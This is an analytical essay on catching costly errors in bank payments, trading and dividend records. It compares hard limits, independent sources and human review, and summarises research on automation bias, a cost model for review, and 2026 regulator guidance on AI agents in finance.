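The checker at Citibank approved the Revlon payment and then found the mistake the next day. Carelessness alone does not explain the initial approval, because the approval screen showed settings that matched a false belief about the software. The reconciliation compared the payments Citibank expected with those it had made, so it could reveal the mistake despite that belief.

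The reconciliation happened after the money had left the bank. Reconciliation was still in time to correct the $81 trillion credit because Citigroup controlled the customer's account. Checking a transaction against a different record is therefore most useful before the money moves.

Hard limits worked much faster. They blocked $248 billion of the basket even though the trader had chosen to proceed, without anyone having to read a message. But they could block only what someone had thought to limit, at the level they chose. A person who read the notice could catch a dividend with the wrong record date, but no reasonable size limit would.

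### The errors that nobody hears about

These cases probably make human review look worse than it is, because the errors that become public are mostly those that reviewers missed. If a clerk corrects a wrong amount before approving the payment, there is no loss, no court case and usually no news report.

Suppose that a bank's staff make 1,000 serious errors in a decade and reviewers catch 990 of them. The public may hear only about the ten that reviewers missed. The public record would look the same if staff had made 20 errors and reviewers had caught half of them, so we can't tell from the number of public failures whether reviewers catch 99% of errors or 50%.

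Citigroup's internal figures partly support this point. The bank had ten near misses of $1 billion or more in 2024, according to an internal report that ThinkAdvisor (2025) describes, citing the Financial Times. Quartz defines a near miss as a case in which a bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the money. The $81 trillion credit became public only because the Financial Times saw internal documents almost a year later. The near-miss count would not include errors that reviewers corrected before processing, which may be far more common, but it shows that at least ten very large errors got past the first checks in a single year.

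It is just as difficult for outsiders to see when hard limits work, because the trader corrects the rejected order and nobody publishes a report. The public cases therefore show how each kind of check can fail, but not which kind catches more errors overall.

Firms and their regulators have better information. Citigroup reported the $81 trillion credit to the Federal Reserve and another US banking regulator. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) had asked firms to use their records of incidents and near misses to decide which manual controls to automate first. In January 2022, three months before the trader entered the $444 billion basket, the PRA told Citigroup's broker-dealer that the firm's self-assessment had not addressed this request.

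## Which controls would have caught these errors

Outsiders can try a rough version of the PRA's exercise with the public cases. The two tables below show which of eight controls would have caught each of eleven errors. "Yes" means the control would have caught the error before most of the harm, "maybe" that it might have, and "no" that it would not have. These are judgements made with hindsight, and another person could reasonably mark some differently.

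Agreement among models here means that several models check an entry against the material the staff had. The limits include caps on how far a value may move from the previous one.

| Error | Format checks | Agreement among models | Second independent source | Limits on totals and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket minerals deal, 2025 | No: "yes" was a valid answer | Maybe: they might have found no deal | Yes: no official agreement existed | No: the total was right but went to the wrong people |
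| Grok-linked wallet, 2026 | No: the transfer was valid | Maybe: the message might have fooled them all | Maybe: if the owner kept a list of planned payments | Maybe: if set below $150,000 |
| Moonwell, February 2026 | No: $1.12 was a valid price | Maybe: they might have spotted the missing multiplication | Yes: cbETH was worth about $2,200 | Yes: the price fell by over 99.9% |
| Aave, 2026 | No: each value was in range | No: the contract changed the rate afterwards | Yes: the real rate was above the cap | No: a 3% limit helped cause the error |
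| Samsung Securities, 2018 | No: shares were a valid unit | Maybe: if they read the payment plan | Yes: the depository had no new shares | Yes: over 30 times the shares outstanding |
| Robinhood, 2022 | No: the old share counts were valid numbers | No: the fault was probably in processing | Maybe: if the depository's new figure came before trading | Yes: customers' total was probably 25 times too high |
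| Bithumb, 2026 | No: bitcoin was a valid unit | Maybe: if they read the payment plan | Yes: the plan was in won | Yes: 15 times its holdings |
| Knight, 2012 | No: the orders were well-formed | No: nobody had misread anything | Yes: other software showed that the orders were complete | Yes: a $100 million limit would have acted within a minute |
| Citigroup basket, 2022 | No: index units were a valid choice | Maybe: if they read the trader's plan | Yes: the planned sale was $58 million | Yes: a $4 billion limit on baskets |
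| Revlon payment, 2020 | Maybe: a rule could have required all three boxes | Maybe: the manual had the right instruction | Yes: Revlon had sent only the interest | Maybe: some genuine repayments are this large |
| $81 trillion credit, 2024 | Maybe: if the field allowed fewer digits | Maybe: if they read the original payments | Yes: the original payments totalled $280 | Yes: it exceeded the value of the US stock market |

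The other four controls depend on people or on time. If people reviewed a transaction and missed the error, human approval gets a "no".

| Error | Delay before finality | Human approval of every item | Human review of selected items | Emergency stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket minerals deal | No: it had one, and the vote still went wrong | No: people voted for it | No: a dispute had already sent it to voters | Maybe: if someone could overrule the vote |
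| Grok-linked wallet | Maybe: if the owner was watching | Yes: the owner would hardly have approved it | Maybe: if large transfers went to a person | No: one transfer did all the damage |
| Moonwell | Maybe: a firm noticed in four minutes, but the fix took five days | No: token holders had let it through | Maybe: if a large price change triggered it | Maybe: it would have cut later losses |
| Aave | Maybe: people noticed only after liquidations began | Maybe: someone had to work out the new cap | Maybe: if a new agent's first update triggered it | Maybe: it would have cut later losses |
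| Samsung Securities | Maybe: if staff noticed without any sales | Maybe: a second person might have read the unit | Maybe: the size could have triggered it | Maybe: a faster halt would have cut the sales |
| Robinhood | Maybe: if staff noticed without any sales | Maybe: if someone compared the share counts | Maybe: if a late notice triggered it | Maybe: a faster halt would have cut the sales |
| Bithumb | Maybe: if staff noticed without any sales | Maybe: the approval step was missing | Maybe: the size could have triggered it | Yes: a halt kept most of the credits inside |
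| Knight | Maybe: if staff compared orders with trades | Maybe: a second technician could have checked the update | No: nobody could review orders at that speed | Maybe: it would have shortened the 45 minutes |
| Citigroup basket | Maybe: the trader noticed only after sales began | No: the trader confirmed it twice | No: 711 warnings had already singled it out | Maybe: an earlier one would have cut the loss |
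| Revlon payment | Yes: a routine check found it the next morning | No: three people approved it | No: a reviewer would have seen the same screen | No: nobody noticed until the next day |
| $81 trillion credit | Yes: an employee noticed after 90 minutes | No: a second employee missed it | Maybe: if software told the reviewer what was odd | No: the credit posted in one step |

A second independent source gets nine "yes" marks, limits get seven, and human approval of every item gets one. The gap is probably smaller in practice, because anyone who already knows how an error happened can easily pick the source that would have exposed it. Having such a source is also not enough. Citibank had one for the Revlon payment and did not use it in time.

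The marks also don't account for false alarms, so a control that blocked every transaction would get eleven "yes" marks. Format checks do worst partly because the errors they stop rarely become incidents. Errors that a reviewer corrects also rarely become incidents.

Most of the delays are rated "maybe" because people noticed the errors through their effects. At Aave, a risk firm saw unusual liquidations, and the Citigroup trader saw an exposure that grew as the shares sold. A delay would have postponed those signs along with the damage, so it helps only if someone uses the time to check the record against another source, as Citibank's staff did the morning after the Revlon payment.

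Dividends often have no second source to check against, so the main alternative is to have a person read the notice. How well this control works depends heavily on how well people check a model's work.

### How well people check a reliable system

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of language models that audit software, describes the two kinds of error that automation bias produces. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving an incorrect dividend of €4.50 because the model extracted it. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system did not flag.

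*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on a task much like checking dividend records. In it, 2,784 people in the US checked suggested values for carbon dioxide emissions against tables from company reports. Each person was due to see ten suggestions, which appeared to come from an AI system but were controlled by the researchers, who knew which were wrong. Participants were randomly assigned to eight groups, which differed in whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong, whether anyone who flagged an error also had to correct it, and whether accurate work earned a bonus.

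People who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions. Offering a bonus had no consistent effect. The best predictor of performance was a person's attitude to AI, which the researchers had measured in a separate survey a week earlier. Sceptics found errors more reliably than enthusiasts.

The first result matters for the design of review screens. If approving a record takes one click and rejecting it means filling in a form, a tired clerk has a reason to approve. A firm could let the clerk reject a record with one click and leave the correction to a colleague.

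Clerks may do better than these participants, who were online survey-takers with no stake in the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers earn more by hurrying. All four studies without automation bias used experts on tasks that matched their work. However, the people who approved the Revlon payment were also doing their own jobs, and they missed the error.

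Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI system's estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI support (about 7%), wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement about whether the percentage was above 25%. In another 29, right advice led an expert to correct a mistake. The 7% understates the influence of wrong advice, because the 560 include assessments where the advice was right. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

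Rare errors are even harder to catch. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research showing that people monitoring for a signal detect it less well as it becomes rarer and as they monitor for longer. A clerk who spends five minutes on each record can check 96 in an eight-hour day. If the model gets one record in 1,000 wrong, the clerk sees an error about every ten working days. If it gets one in 10,000 wrong, the clerk sees an error about every five months. A more accurate model therefore makes it harder for the clerk to stay alert, and an experiment with ten suggestions per person cannot measure this effect.

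Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) described checking AI output less when they were in a hurry or when the stakes seemed low. Some stayed involved but checked only whether the output seemed plausible. This is reasonable for an unimportant email. A routine dividend also looks unimportant, but a reviewer who checks only for plausibility could miss a reading of €0.54 instead of €0.45.

Showing reviewers more of the model's work has had limited success. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors from its output alone and need to supervise it as it runs. But *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies in which participants missed small but important errors even when they could see a detailed list of the agent's steps. A new display that stated the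 task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. Such a display could save a firm time, but its reviewers' added confidence would not be evidence that their reviews were more accurate.

### Entering the value first

The most promising change is to have people commit to an answer before they see the model's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports two experiments on legal judgements. When the AI's assessment was wrong, people who judged a case before seeing it were closer to what the testimonies supported than people who saw the assessment first. Judging first did not clearly reduce accuracy when the AI was right. Seeing the assessment first appeared to help in the first experiment, but the difference was not significant in the second, which had a larger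 sample.

For a dividend, the clerk would type the amount, currency and dates from the notice, and ordinary software would compare them with the model's record. If the clerk enters €0.45 and the model €4.50, the payment stops. The clerk should not then be able to change the entry to match the model, because the pathology experts gave up 38 correct judgements even though they had made their own estimates first. Instead, a second person who has seen neither value could read the notice.

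*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) used a similar order to collect research results. People extracted the data, GPT-4 checked it against the papers, and a person settled any disagreements. This works only if the model is a good checker. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025) planted errors in extracted data and asked a model to find them. The model caught one of ten wrong publication dates and none of the 40 cells made wrong by swapping rows or columns, and it cited page numbers in support of those cells. Newer models would probably do better, but having the model extract the values separately avoids the problem, because software can then compare the two records.

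Typing in every field would use up most of the time the model saves. A firm could limit this step to the fields that determine who receives how much and when, which might be six out of 20.

Explanations help less reliably. *Trusting the Tool* notes that they can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when they make checking the output easier than doing the task alone. A link to the sentence stating the dividend is therefore likely to be more useful than a paragraph of the model's reasoning.

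### When review pays for itself

Whether a review is worth its cost depends on five quantities. Let *p* be the probability that a record is wrong, *L* the loss if it is, *r* the share of that loss the firm can recover, *d* the probability that a reviewer detects the error, and *c* the cost of the review. Without a review, the expected loss is *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*). A review removes a share *d* of this, so it pays if

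*d* × *p* × *L* × (1 − *r*) > *c*

Suppose that a reviewer catches 60% of errors, one record in 1,000 is wrong, and the firm can recover 90% of a mistaken payment. For the misplaced decimal point that turns a €90 million dividend into €900 million, the loss is €810 million:

0.6 × 0.001 × €810,000,000 × 0.1 = €48,600

At a labour cost of €36 an hour, that would pay for 1,350 hours of review. For an error of €10,000, the same calculation gives €0.60, or one minute. The shifted record date, which caused €900,000 to be paid to the wrong investors, would justify €54, or an hour and a half of review.

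A five-minute review costs €3 at this rate. The table shows how large the loss from an error must be for the review to pay for itself if the reviewer catches 60% of errors.

| Probability that a record is wrong | Firm can recover 90% | Firm can recover nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | €5,000 | €500 |
| 0.1% | €50,000 | €5,000 |
| 0.01% | €500,000 | €50,000 |

The second column is closer to how most blockchains work. Making the model ten times more accurate raises the threshold tenfold, and so does being able to recover 90% of a wrong payment. For a firm that can't improve its model, better rules for recovering money may be the cheaper way to reduce the number of reviews it needs.

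The rule can also be applied separately to records that a system classifies as safe. In Kota's experiment, the strictest filter settled 47% of questions with 97.87% accuracy, so about 2.1% of the settled answers were wrong. If none of the lost money can be recovered, a €3 review of each settled answer would be worth its cost when an error would lose more than about €235. Agreement and high confidence would justify skipping the review only for very small sums.

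Two systems with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, which is far below what payments need, people had to review 39.2% of one system's cases and 29.6% of the other's. On 10,000 records, the difference would be 960 reviews, or €2,880. A firm that chooses a system by accuracy alone could miss this cost.

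### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each record separately, but a change to a prompt or model can make many records wrong on the same day. Suppose a firm processes 1,000 dividends, each with a 0.1% chance of an error that costs €100,000 after recoveries. The expected loss is €100,000 whether or not the errors are related. If they are independent, the chance of losing more than €500,000 is about 0.06%. If a single fault makes either all the records wrong or none of them, there is a 0.1% chance of losing €100 million, which could bankrupt the firm.

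Shared faults do have one advantage, which is that a small sample can reveal them. If every record in a batch is wrong and a reviewer has a 60% chance of noticing the error in each, the chance of missing it in all of ten records is

0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001

Ten reviews cost €30, but the firm has to hold the whole batch until the reviewer finishes. The calculation also fails if the reviewer shares the false belief that led to the error, as the three people at Citibank did.

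The values of *p* and *d* are also uncertain. The results of Chainlink's first pilot, for example, were consistent with an error rate of up to nearly 14%. At 14%, the justified cost of reviewing a record with €10,000 at stake rises from €0.60 to €84. A firm can estimate *d* by planting known errors among the records and counting how many its reviewers find, provided that software removes the planted errors before payment. It would need to plant several kinds of error, because a reviewer who nearly always spots a tenfold amount may rarely spot a date that is off by one day. The planted errors would also need to be rare, or reviewers would be more alert than usual.

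Reviewers can also make correct records wrong, which Beck and colleagues measured as "overcorrection" alongside missed errors. If reviewers wrongly stop 1% of correct records and each costs €50 to sort out, that adds about €0.50 to the average cost of a review.

The largest omission may be that the firm that pays for the review often doesn't bear the loss. A data vendor whose contract excludes liability has little to lose from a wrong dividend, so it would find almost no review worth the cost. The custodians and investors who rely on its file might gladly share the cost of a €50 review, but somebody would have to arrange that.

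### The case for full automation

Supporters of full automation can point out that people make mistakes too. The errors at Samsung Securities and all three at Citigroup began with employees' entries. Nobody appears to have published error rates for both clerks and models on corporate actions.

A model could cost less than a clerk even if it makes more mistakes. Suppose the clerk gets 0.05% of records wrong and the model 0.1%, the clerk costs €3 a record, and the firm can recover 90% of any loss. The model's extra errors then cost less than the clerk's time as long as the average error costs under €60,000 before recovery. A firm could spend the savings on a second source of data, which would have caught more of the errors in the tables than another reviewer would have.

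Delay costs money as well. Jonny Ruck, the chief executive of IntelliActions, said in Asset Servicing Times' *Making corporate actions risk visible* that missed deadlines and wrongly processed choices can force a custodian to compensate clients and can cost investors money. Suppose a company offers shareholders €10 in cash or €11 in new shares for each share they hold, and pays cash to anyone who doesn't choose in time. An investor with 100,000 shares who misses the deadline because a notice was waiting for review loses €100,000. Ruck's company sells software that helps firms find such losses, but the interview presents AI as a tool, not a complete solution.

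The argument is much weaker for ordinary dividends. At an interest rate of 3%, paying €90 million a day late costs shareholders about €7,400 in total, and an investor owed €4,500 loses 37 cents. The notice also usually arrives days before the payment, so a review need not cause any delay.

Full automation is therefore easiest to defend for small, reversible payments under a daily limit on total payouts, and hard to defend for large payments that nobody can recover. Few organisations seem to let AI agents work without human involvement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

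### What supervisors ask of firms

In April 2026, the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on managing model risk. Its principles apply only to models that are neither generative nor agentic. The OCC (2026) and other agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use generative AI and agents.

On 4 November, the OCC (2026) published a framework that its examiners may use for these newer systems. The framework calls them "super intelligence", a term from a recent executive order that it also applies to ordinary AI. Its central idea is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.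 By this standard, a model that fills in dividend records deserves more attention if a payment system acts on its output automatically.

The OCC's framework distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves an output before anyone uses it, from a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Intervening in practice is hard if losses can start within seconds, as they did at Moonwell. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists factors that may determine which kind of oversight a bank needs, including the potential consequences, reversibility and volume. The first two correspond to *L* and *r* in the review rule. The OCC also suggests monitoring rare events that could cause serious harm as well as average performance, and testing how to suspend a system and recover from its failures.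 But Morrison Foerster notes that the framework creates no enforceable requirements for banks.

In the UK, the FCA's November 2026 guidance leaves responsibility with the regulated firm and its senior managers, even if another company supplied the AI system. Firms should be able to show that they understand how much autonomy a system has, what risks it creates, and which controls can manage those risks in real time and under stress (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026). The FCA also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent, and what liabilities that could create. A month earlier, it had announced plans for a framework on agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution (PYMNTS, *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026).

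The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that cover all financial institutions and all forms of AI. Firms should meet the first set of expectations from October 2027 and the rest by October 2028, according to *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026). MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on whether agents need further guidance. An industry white paper written under a MAS programme proposes rules for how firms authorise an agent's actions, when a person has to step in, and what the firm records at each decision (Allen & Gledhill, *MAS publishes white paper on safeguards for AI agents in finance*).

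In its guidelines, MAS also expects firms to manage the risks of AI that third parties use, as Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reported. A custodian that buys dividend records from a data vendor would therefore have to ask whether a model filled them in.
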